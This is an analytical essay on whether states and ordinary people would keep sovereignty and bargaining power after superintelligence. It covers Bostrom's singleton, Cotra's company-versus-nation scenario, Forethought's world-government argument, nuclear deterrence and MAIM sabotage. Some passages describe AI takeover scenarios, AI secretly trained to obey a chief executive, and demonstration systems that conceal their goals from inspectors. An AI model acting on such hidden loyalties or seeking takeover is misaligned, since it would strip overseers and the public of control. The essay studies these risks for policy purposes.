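# Whether sovereign states and human negotiating power would survive superintelligence

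## What the question asks: sovereignty, negotiating power and decisive advantage

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and military planning. Nobody has built it, and people who expect it to be built disagree about its political effects. Some expect several governments to stay independent and ordinary people to keep some negotiating power. Others expect one developer or state to gain an advantage that nobody else can counter.

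The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023) quotes it for a military readership. An enhanced human could also meet this definition, but the political dispute is about machines.

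The idea of an intelligence explosion is half a century older. The British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat every human at all intellectual activities would also be the best designer of machines. It could build a better successor, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good (1966) called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The use of the word "singularity" for this break owes much to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. The post-singularity world is the world after an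 intelligence explosion, once superintelligence is in use.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026 by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, gave the idea a more practical form. It defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress happening in months or less. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. Developers can run many copies of an AI system at once, so a system that could do this research would add the equivalent of millions of researchers. Those would help to build better systems, and the effective workforce would grow again. As a sign that the process may have begun, the researchers cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level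 supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic was measuring its own work, and the figure does not show that the remaining 74% will also be automated. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, the researchers say that limits on computing hardware, research tasks that resist automation, and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent an explosion.

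### Decisive advantage and the singleton

The same researchers warn that a small lead in AI could become decisive for a company or a state, and that even the prospect of this could set off an international conflict. In his book, Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that an actor's technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses this definition and examines whether economic growth alone could give a country such an advantage.

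The bar for a decisive strategic advantage is high. A large nuclear power can destroy much of the world today but still cannot rule it. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that domination may require safety from every existing or future attack, which is much more than the power to destroy. The advantage is also relative to the rivals of the day, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The definition concerns only the ability to dominate, which its holder may never use. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), an essay also published by AI Impacts, argues that a single project might well gain this ability but leaves open whether it would use it.

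A singleton is a state of the world rather than, like a decisive advantage, a position that one actor holds. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine could be one. Many independent agents may pursue their own goals inside a singleton, much as citizens do in a liberal state.

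Bostrom's two concepts, a decisive advantage and a singleton, can each exist without the other. A state could hold a decisive advantage and decline to rule. A singleton could form without conquest if governments agreed to one, or if all advanced societies came to share the same basic values. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond. The historian Arnold Toynbee's *Peace, Empire, and World Government* (1967) gives a related reason not to treat the present system as permanent, observing that separate sovereign states are not the only way people have organised themselves politically in about 5,000 years of civilisation.

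### Two distinctions and four outcomes

Sovereignty has a legal side and a practical one. In law, a state has final authority over its territory, and other states acknowledge this with treaties and embassies. In practice, a state is sovereign to the extent that it can refuse outsiders' demands and live with the consequences. A government can have much of one kind of sovereignty and little of the other. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, yet it has its own army, courts and elections. The reverse could happen to a middle power, meaning a state with a substantial economy but no frontier AI developer of its own, if its hospitals, tax office and electricity grid all ran on one foreign company's AI. If the company wanted a tax law changed and could switch the service off, parliament would keep its legal authority over the law but have little practical freedom to refuse.

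A state can be strong while its citizens have little negotiating power, which is the ability to obtain terms because others need one's consent, work, money or restraint. Governments have needed all of these from their own people, who pay taxes, serve as soldiers and carry out orders as officials. If obedient machines filled those roles, a government could become stronger against foreign rivals while its citizens had less to withhold. Forethought describes an extreme case, in which a small group stages a coup in the United States and uses obedient AIs to automate the government and the broader economy. The September 2026 paper warns, in a passage that HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* quotes in Romanian, that an intelligence explosion could seriously erode the checks on power both within and between states.

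The fate of states still matters to the people in them, because having many states limits the damage if one goes bad. Bostrom lists several ways this happens: rivals overtake or invade the bad state, part of its population emigrates, foreign technology seeps in, and more successful societies serve as a model for reform or revolution. None of this would happen in a bad singleton. Emigration gives a citizen an outside option, meaning what a party gets if it reaches no agreement. With several sovereign states, people have that option even if their own government gives them nothing, as long as some other state wants them.

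Writers on the subject often sort the possible outcomes into unipolar, where one actor holds final power; multipolar, where several do; and catastrophe. These categories don't distinguish what happens to governments from what happens to the people they govern. Considering separately whether each group keeps its power gives four outcomes.

States and people may both keep their negotiating power. Forethought imagines superintelligent systems, built in America, that instruct workers in existing German factories on how to make new kinds of robots. Several AI companies compete for the business, so the German firms may keep most of the gain. Germany can refuse one supplier because it can switch to another, and its workers can still stop the production line. The workers' position is more fragile, because once robots build the next robots, they will need another source of power, such as ownership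 or a vote that officials continue to respect.

States may instead keep their position while people lose theirs. In one story in the online essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the nuclear powers move all frontier AI development into a single complex of data centres, inspect one another, and build a superintelligence that aims to please their administrations. This protects the governments from one another but does not protect their citizens, who could not stop the army or the tax office with a general strike if machines staffed both. States without nuclear weapons have no say in the arrangement either. The essay counts the arrangement as multipolar, but if the joint system became strong enough to block every challenge, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, run by a committee.

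One authority could also rule and grant people rights. In another story in the essay, a single state reaches superintelligence first, gains a decisive advantage and then gives it up, so that all humans, most of whom had no bargaining power until then, get a roughly equal say in the future. Bostrom's democratic world republic would look similar to its people. People in such a world might live very well. Their security would depend on whether the authority had really bound itself or could take the rights back, because they did not get those rights by having something it needed.

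Other states may lose their sovereignty, and their citizens may lose their negotiating power. If a nuclear state built superintelligence in secret, it could make arbitrary demands of every other country, backed by autonomous weapons or by defences against nuclear attack. Other governments might keep their formal institutions, but their decisions would stand only while the leading state did not object, and their citizens could not emigrate to anywhere outside its control.

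### Bargaining, and where it stops

Negotiating power can vanish without anyone breaking a law, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a factory owner and a group of workers can produce 100 together. Without an agreement, the owner would get 20 and the workers, who can find other jobs, would get 30. These amounts are their outside options. An agreement therefore adds 100 − 20 − 30 = 50. If they split this surplus equally, each side gets its outside option plus 25, so the owner receives 45 and the workers 55.

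Now the owner buys machines that produce 90 without any workers. Every other employer does the same, so the workers' alternative falls from 30 to 0. Agreement adds only 100 − 90 − 0 = 10, which the two sides split equally, so the owner gets 95 and the workers get 5. The workers are as skilled as before and the total is still 100, but the owner now loses very little without them.

Much of the harm to the workers comes from the fall in their own outside option. If they had kept an outside option of 30, from land, savings or a secure public payment, they would have refused an offer of 5. The two outside options would then have totalled 120, more than an agreement could yield, so the sides would have parted and the workers would have kept their 30. Actual wages after full automation would also depend on other things, such as how scarce the machines remained. The same arithmetic works for states,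 and Forethought applies it to trade, arguing that a country with more than half of world output could do without the rest of the world, and could in theory accept only deals that preserve its ability to outgrow everyone else.

All of this assumes that either side can walk away and keep what it has. Suppose instead that the owner can seize the whole 100 at a cost of 2, and can also do 40 of damage to the workers' homes. The owner's outside option is now 98 and the workers' is −40. The same formula gives the owner 119 and the workers −19, so the workers hand over everything and pay another 19 to be left alone. Even then, the owner could return and take more, unless a third party can enforce the deal. Without enforcement, the workers' share depends on what the owner wants and no longer on bargaining. A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to put everyone else in the world in the workers'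 position.

Wealth alone does not give anyone a decisive advantage. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to lose its assets to force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. Even if a developer would get 95 out of 100 in the market, a government may be able to take all of it.

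### The assumption that AI systems obey

Most of this debate assumes that AI systems do what someone tells them. The owner in the example "has" machines, and the leading state "uses" its superintelligence. Good made this condition explicit in 1966, when he asked for a docile machine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper, lists the danger of an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems overpower humanity, separately from that of a human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence.

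Obedient systems might obey the developer, the paying customer, the head of government or the law, and power would be distributed differently in each case. Reluctant soldiers and officials have provided a check on those who give orders. Systems that refused illegal orders would restore part of that check, but it would be removed if they obeyed one person in everything.

If the systems obey nobody, the outside option of 90 belongs to the machines, and presidents and factory workers share the same weak bargaining position. Having several superintelligences instead of one would not necessarily help, since they could balance one another without needing anything from people. In *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an AI takeover is the most likely single result, and nearly every scenario, whether one state races ahead or several cooperate, can turn into one. A takeover might be hard to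 recognize. In the reading-group comments, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that it could look like a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them and in charge when the fighting stopped.

Such a system might also lack the caution that has held human governments back. According to Dialogue Review, a management magazine, one of Bostrom's reasons is that people are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, whereas an artificial system might not be. Claims about which state or company would prevail therefore depend on somebody having solved the problem of control.

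### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody has observed a post-singularity world, so all the evidence about it is indirect. Strategic argument can establish what follows from a set of premises and reveal hidden ones. For example, *Counter considerations on AI arms races* shows that the claim that the United States must build advanced AI before China does rests on the thesis that some possible AI technology would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. That thesis needs its own defence, which logic alone will not provide.

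Economic models can be used to calculate how large a lead becomes under stated assumptions, but the result is only as good as the simplification behind it. Forethought calls its own growth models very oversimplified because they treat output as one number, when real growth needs roads, chip-making machines and robots, which no single country produces entirely on its own. Such models are most useful for finding out which quantities matter, for example the speed of technological diffusion (how fast a leader's methods and products spread to others), which researchers still have to measure.

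Historical cases prove that certain things can happen, but they are hard to compare with superintelligence, and even familiar cases are open to dispute. One member of the reading group argued that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Kokotajlo introduced his own historical analogy as at best one argument among many, and later added that it contained a big mistake.

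A scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not that it is likely, and each added detail makes the story more vivid but less probable. Probability estimates, such as Bostrom's "more likely true than not" for the singleton, are considered judgements that nobody can test against past intelligence explosions, because there have been none.

Researchers can directly observe only the conduct of developers and governments. They can track whether the AI a developer uses itself is pulling further ahead of the AI the public can use, a difference called the internal-public gap. They can also record who gave way when a company and a government disagreed. These facts can refute claims that a certain government would never act or that a certain company would never hold a product back. But they come from a time when AI developers still depend on human staff, outside suppliers and the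 protection of a state, and a superintelligence could remove each of those dependencies.

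## Arguments about whether one AI developer could overpower governments

A company today depends on a government to enforce its contracts and protect its buildings, and it has no army if that government turns against it. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that superintelligence could reverse this relationship. Ajeya Cotra is a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. In her scenario, defence increasingly requires AI, and eventually nobody else can defend themselves against one company.

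### Cotra's argument

Cotra thinks people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. This has already begun in software security, where developers use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. She expects auditors to need AI against fraud that is too fast and subtle for humans to follow, and police to need it against armed drones. Eventually every country's military would depend wholly on AI to defend against the AI-run militaries of other countries.

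Dependence on AI does not by itself give power to any one company, since a defence ministry with four suppliers can drop one of them. In his Stratechery essay *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson also starts from the premise that the best defence against AI will be AI, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that the world is safer if many people have it, including as open models that anyone can run. His conclusion holds if the various systems stay roughly equal, and Cotra agrees that they are roughly equal now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and customers can use ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeably.

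Cotra expects those few months to matter much more once AI does most of the work of AI research. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines "AI research parity" as the point when removing the AI systems would first slow research more than removing all the humans would. People would still be better at many parts of the job. Her rough guess is that parity could come within about four years, and that a year later human researchers would only get in the way.

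Suppose that a follower repeats everything the leader does, three months later. If research runs at its old human pace, the leader is three months of work ahead. If AI makes research four times faster, the follower's defences are one year out of date, measured at the old pace. If AI makes it twenty times faster, they are five years out of date. In either case the follower reaches the leader's present level after three months, so to use its advantage the leader must, within that time, either do something that others cannot undo or find a way to slow them down.

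How much a company could do in three months depends on takeoff speed, roughly how long it takes to get from human-level AI to radical superintelligence. Another essay in Planned Obsolescence measures it by the pace of progress in physical technology. On the fast view, AI systems improve their own software until, within months, they far exceed humans, and then invent in months, weeks or days what would have taken human scientists centuries. On the slow view, AI cannot improve itself so quickly until machines also run the chip factories and power plants, so the change takes years and outsiders can see it happening. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect only somewhat faster research, with no takeoff.

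The step from a small lead to a vast one is therefore the weakest in her argument, and she says it depends on takeoff speed. She thinks there is "a good chance" that a company a few months ahead at research parity would soon have AI vastly more powerful than its competitors' systems, but she gives no probability. If takeoff is slow, the leader would have better products for a while, but governments could buy similar ones from its rivals.

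If the gap did become vast, Cotra writes, we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". She describes two ways the company could then hold power. It could sell its AI to the police and the army but train it to obey the chief executive, which would be like staffing the government with foreign double agents. Or it could keep its best AI for its own use and develop weapons with it that would threaten the US military.

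A careful buyer could test the system for hidden loyalties, but Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that inspectors may fail to detect them, especially if the developer is technically far ahead of the inspectors. It notes that researchers have already built demonstration systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. A company that kept its best AI to itself would have no customer to deceive, but it would need to turn designs into weapons without the government noticing.

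Cotra considers keeping several companies level with one another, but thinks this would be hard to arrange, and a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its systems safe. She is more interested in two legal requirements, with a third party verifying compliance. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company could have the best AI to itself. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly changing this. One reader of the essay asked why governments should not instead try to prevent anyone from reaching research parity. That would keep the problem from arising, but would require much more restraint from everyone.

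### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes a broader argument about the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The project could belong to a company, a government or several governments. Forethought describes the note as work in progress.

Somebody has to decide whom an AGI obeys. Developers can write down how the system should behave, but no document covers every case, and someone must have the right to change it. The most obvious choice is the governing board of the project that develops the AGI. That would give the project ultimate control over its AGI and its later systems.

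If AGI set off a large intelligence explosion, superintelligence would soon follow, and the project that built the AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage unless others quickly stopped it. Forethought suggests that the project might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. It calls these possibilities speculative.

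At that point the project would decide what happened next for the whole world. It could give power back, for example by handing political leaders the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), but nobody could force it to. The project would have become a de facto world government, without anyone having planned a conquest, because it had final control over what its systems did.

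Forethought thinks this outcome is more likely the faster an intelligence explosion is, the longer it lasts, and the less the project needs from outsiders while it happens. It says that nobody yet knows any of these things about an explosion, and that the evidence cannot rule out an extreme case. This uncertainty is a good reason to prepare for a de facto world government, but it does not show that one is likely.

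Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to reach this position, because its government starts with far more hard power, can monitor it, and can seize it by force. A single government's project would face only foreign pressure, such as threats to go to war or cut off chip-making components. A consortium of governments would face even less, because it might include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer countries to oppose it.

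Even so, Forethought says the possibility of a world government makes a consortium more desirable. Company boards were never meant to govern political power. An AGI that obeyed its chief executive would probably lead to autocracy, and one that obeyed the board would put the world under the company's largest shareholders, unless the chief executive started ignoring them. Forethought also expects a government would take over a private project anyway, in haste and without foreign partners. If several governments shared control from the beginning, the others could resist one that became authoritarian.

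Of the three kinds of project, Forethought favours the one that outsiders would find hardest to stop. It accepts this drawback because it thinks some project may become a world government in any case, and it would rather have several governments in charge than one person. In its report on coups, it advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks. The two positions are compatible only because Forethought does not claim in the note that a joint project is best overall.

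Forethought would limit membership in the project to democracies. It doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy, and it argues that including everyone would bring only a modest gain. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while expanding from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. But counting in orders of magnitude makes excluding billions of people look like a small loss, even though they would also have to live under the project's decisions.

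The coalition would weight its members' votes, because with one vote per country, people in each of about 100 small countries would have at least a hundred times the voting power of an American. The weights would be fixed so that no country could gain votes by rapidly creating digital citizens, though Forethought admits they could eventually become very disproportionate. The arrangement would be temporary, and members would be bound to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat once did. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible promises that the project would respect their sovereignty, because otherwise they might steal the technology, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack.

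Once the project had a decisive advantage, nobody outside it could enforce the deadline or the promises. They would hold only if member governments kept some way to stop the system, such as control over the data centres on their territory, and were willing to use it against one another.

### What a government can do to a company

Thompson argues that a government with a monopoly on force would not tolerate a private rival. He wrote during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 over limits on military use of the company's AI. If AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, he says, a company that insists on deciding how the military may use it is building a power base that could rival the US military. Unless the company accepted a subordinate position, he argues, the government would destroy it or remove its chief executive. His argument is about incentives and does not depend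 on whether current law would allow this.

Current US law gives the government considerable power over AI developers, although the limits of that power are unclear. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, examines a Korean War-era statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The government regularly uses the Act to have its own orders filled first. The president can also require companies to accept contracts and can allocate their services, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Courts might not let the government demand a product that a company does not make, such as a model retrained without its safety limits, and forced retraining could also violate the company's freedom of speech.

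A company that received a formal order would probably obey under protest, because refusal is a crime, and immediately ask a court to block the order. Rozenshtein adds that a credible threat may change a company's behaviour without any order. The Act was due to expire in September 2026 unless Congress extended it again, but Congress could also replace it with a stronger law.

The US government would probably try other controls before seizing an AI company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects it to first require reports and tests, then control who may use certain models, and then involve companies in classified work. The government would consider a formal takeover only if all this failed or a crisis occurred. Companies would stay in private hands but increasingly operate like defence contractors. In June 2026 the government used export controls against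 a particular frontier model, for the first known time according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was disabling two models for all customers, although it disputed the government's concern.

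The company in that case had no superintelligence and many reasons to obey. Cotra's company would be different, because officials might not know there was anything to seize. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Segal observes that the leading developers understand their technology better than regulators do, so a dramatic breakthrough could catch governments unprepared. According to the Cairo Review, a government that learned too late about a jump in capability might move towards nationalisation. In a fast takeoff, the company could already have its advantage by then.

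The dependence Cotra describes would also make it harder for a government to seize an AI company than Forethought suggests. A government has more hard power than a company as long as its soldiers and weapons follow its orders. If the army ran on the company's AI, an order to seize the company might have to pass through systems the company controlled. Governments could avoid this by buying military AI from several suppliers and keeping some forces that work without it, but they would have to do so before they became dependent.

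Only some governments have these powers. The United States can send police to an American company's offices, but Kenya and Portugal cannot. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. A company could therefore override the government of a middle power while fully obeying the United States, and Forethought's reasons for ranking companies last would not protect the middle power. In China, Segal sees little doubt that the Communist Party is in command. The Cairo Review adds that the Chinese government already has so many ways to steer its companies that it has less need to seize them.

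### Suppliers and staff

An AI developer also needs chips, electricity and data centres, and it gets many of these from other companies that a government can pressure. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who did technical work at such a lab for a few years, describes how officials could redirect chip deliveries, delay permits or give another developer priority on the power grid. Suppliers can also act on their own. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards on one of the models that Anthropic later disabled.

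These levers may be too slow for the case that worries Cotra. Chip orders take months or years to fill, so a missed delivery would barely affect a company that already had enough chips for a software-based intelligence explosion. A power cut would work immediately, but someone would first have to recognize the danger and order it.

The company would still have to turn its inventions into physical power. Cotra treats AI production, the whole chain of chips, factories and power plants, as a separate milestone that AI reaches after research. Until AI reaches that milestone, a company with superintelligence would need other people's factories and workers. A specialised supplier might hold out for good terms, since it could wait a few months and deal with the runner-up instead. But it would have little reason to refuse an attractive offer if it did not recognise what it was helping to build.

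People disagree about how long this dependence will last. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thinks a population of AI systems able to survive and grow without any humans is plausible within 5–10 years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debates her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), believes it might never happen. If Lee is right, suppliers will keep some negotiating power however capable the software becomes.

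The company's own staff are another obstacle to it seizing power. In jhallard's account, a handful of researchers can make the difference between a leading lab and a mediocre one. Many are rich, and they can easily move to a competitor. They could refuse to help, or report the attempt. They also make it harder for the government to take over the company. jhallard imagines a case in which officials force a company to remove its model's safety limits, senior researchers then leave, investors lose confidence, and the government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

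AI could remove this obstacle by doing the researchers' work, just as it could replace a ruler's soldiers and officials. jhallard points out that this would also make the company easier to control. A government can threaten 15 executives with legal liability or replace them through the board more easily than it can control 200 irreplaceable researchers. It might therefore gain control by waiting for automation. But the same automation would bring the company close to Cotra's research parity, so a government that waited might find that the company had already pulled far ahead.

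### When a company and a head of government work together

All these checks depend on the government wanting to restrain the company. A president or prime minister who wanted to escape elections and courts might prefer an alliance with it. The company could provide AI that obeyed the leader, and the leader could protect the company from regulators and competitors. The government's soldiers, its access to the company's secrets and its power to seize the company would then help the alliance.

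Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, distinguishes three threats: someone could subvert the existing military in a coup, a private group could build its own armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. Only the private army requires a company strong enough to defeat the state, and the other two could happen with a much smaller technical lead.

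One reader of Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. In this reader's view, the executive branch would decide in detail what values AI systems follow and when companies release them. Nationalisation would stop a company from overpowering the state, but it could give the same power to one politician. A government-led project like the one Forethought prefers also carries this risk, which is why Forethought wants several governments to share control.

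Forethought proposes that, within a country, both the legislature and the executive have enough technical expertise to oversee AI projects, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Cotra's requirement that AI obey the law would restrain a president as well as a company's chief executive. But someone would have to decide what the law meant in a disputed case, and a leader who controlled both the legislature and the courts could make almost any order legal.

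Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. It hopes that some would survive, and that many leaders would never consider a coup unless they saw a clear opportunity. It also argues that even powerful people have reason to support such safeguards now, because none of them knows who will have the strongest AI. They will have less reason to do so if one company takes the lead in AI and its allies in government can see this.

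## Arguments about whether one state could dominate all others

Unlike a company, a government that controlled the leading AI project would have no higher authority to fear. Its main obstacle would be other states' nuclear weapons. A country with far better drones, cyberweapons and factories than its rivals could defeat their armies and still lose its cities to nuclear strikes the same day.

### What it would take to defeat nuclear retaliation

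Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, meaning retaliation with weapons that survive an attack. Washington and Moscow endorsed this principle in a 1990 joint statement, which gave priority to "highly survivable systems" that a first strike could not reliably destroy. The weaker side can deter the stronger without being able to win a war. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the United States might prevail in an all-out war with China but will not risk a major American city to do so.

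A state trying to disarm a nuclear rival would have to meet a very high standard. Suppose the rival has 500 warheads, and the attacker can stop each one, on the ground or in flight, with 99% reliability. On average, five would still get through. For a 90% chance that none does, the attacker would have to stop each warhead about 99.98% of the time, assuming that failures are independent. But failures might be linked. One successful attack on a command network could disable a whole arsenal, and one flaw in a missile shield could let every warhead through.

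Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence could meet this standard. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his claim that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He expects better sensors and targeting, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Amadori and colleagues also list cyberattacks that completely disable an enemy's ability to retaliate.

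Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that an early superintelligence might fail to prevent a rival's nuclear retaliation. Governments can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, which would protect them from most hacking. Swarms of tiny drones might block missile launchers with small explosions, but they would probably miss some, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. Missile interceptors take time to build, and a rival that saw thousands of them leaving the factories could build more missiles or attack before the defense was ready.

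Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it greatly increased military capability in an extremely short time and also undermined nuclear deterrence. If capability rose gradually, other states could stay roughly level by building their own systems, or see where the project was heading and interfere. A leader might also pull ahead slowly through economic growth, but Katzke and Futerman consider this less likely because other states would have plenty of warning and the technology would spread across borders.

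### Dominance below the nuclear level

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang use the term "strategic monopoly" for the position of a state whose AI lead leaves others unable to resist it. A state could also gain a great deal from the weaker position of dominance below the nuclear level, in which it would win any conventional or cyber conflict but could not safely attack a nuclear power. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja write that most military gaps today are of this weaker kind, which other states can tolerate. They think sole possession of superintelligence would be different, mainly because its owner could keep developing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

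A state that led in superintelligence might end sovereignty in practice for most of the world, because only a handful of states have nuclear weapons. Russia could still refuse a demand to change its government, but Brazil or Indonesia could refuse only if a nuclear power was willing to protect it. Even nuclear states would be safe only where their threats were believable. A government might retaliate to prevent its own overthrow, but would be unlikely to do so over the loss of an export market or a friendly regime abroad, and the leading state could take those one at a time. The leading state might also choose not to dominate others, as the United States did not conquer the world while it alone had atomic bombs.

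Delaney defines a decisive strategic advantage as one that would almost certainly let a state achieve its aims against any adversary, though it might suffer heavy losses, such as a few cities or forgone trade. He reserves the term "overwhelming strategic advantage" for a state that could win with negligible losses. An American government with only a decisive advantage might prefer to leave China alone and get rich, but China would have to rely on that preference for as long as the American lead lasted.

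### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals would probably try to stop a bid for dominance before it succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their proposal of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) on this expectation. Under MAIM, major powers threaten to disable any AI project that might give a rival control over them. Sabotage would begin with covert interference and cyberattacks. If those failed, it could escalate to missile strikes on data centres and power plants, and eventually to attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

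The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. A state would not have to admit to the sabotage for the threat to work, because a developer that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it.

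Hendrycks and Khoja, writing in 2025, believe states can already sabotage a rival's AI development. The most advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and most developers had lax security at the time. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money away from research.

The main trigger they propose is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with almost no human involvement. Such research could set off an intelligence explosion. They also want governments to negotiate inspections, tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that look like preparing to seek dominance. The original paper recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

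### Could rivals see the bid?

A state can only stop a project it knows about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres are easy to count but may be poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can do the same work with less hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that cost much less to build than its American competitors' models. Spies would also have to watch many developers at many sites, and a breakthrough could come before they understood what was happening. The information they needed to monitor a rival's work would also help their own country copy it, so the rival could not tell whether they were there to monitor the work or steal it.

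It is dangerous for a state to either overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress toward superintelligence. An AI Frontiers article describes a scenario in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence. Suppose Washington counts Chinese domination as a loss of 100 and the conflict that would follow an American strike as a loss of 20. If a strike were certain to stop the project, it would look better than waiting once Washington saw more than a 20% chance that China was about to succeed. At that threshold, four in five strikes would hit a project that was not about to succeed. China could make the same calculation, and might attack first because it expected to be attacked.

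The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, objects to the trigger itself. *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that general AI systems improve at many tasks at once, so a model that is better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. A developer could therefore approach full automation in small steps, none of which seemed to justify a war. MIRI also argues that the inspection plan is circular, because governments are supposed to secure inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

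Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from autonomous research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But an attack on a power grid is sudden and obvious, while research automation advances gradually inside private companies, so a vague threat might leave both sides unsure whether anyone had crossed the line.

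### Would sabotage work?

Sabotage may delay a project without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good copy after an attack. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are in many buildings with different owners, and operators who noticed an attack could switch off the power before it spread.

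MIRI argues that a state pursuing world domination, or trying to escape it, may accept a delay in its AI development. Rivals would then have to threaten broader punishment, such as attacks on other industries, which is much more likely to lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how progress in AI could also force rivals to escalate their threats. If better surveillance and security made covert sabotage impossible, they could only threaten missile attacks.

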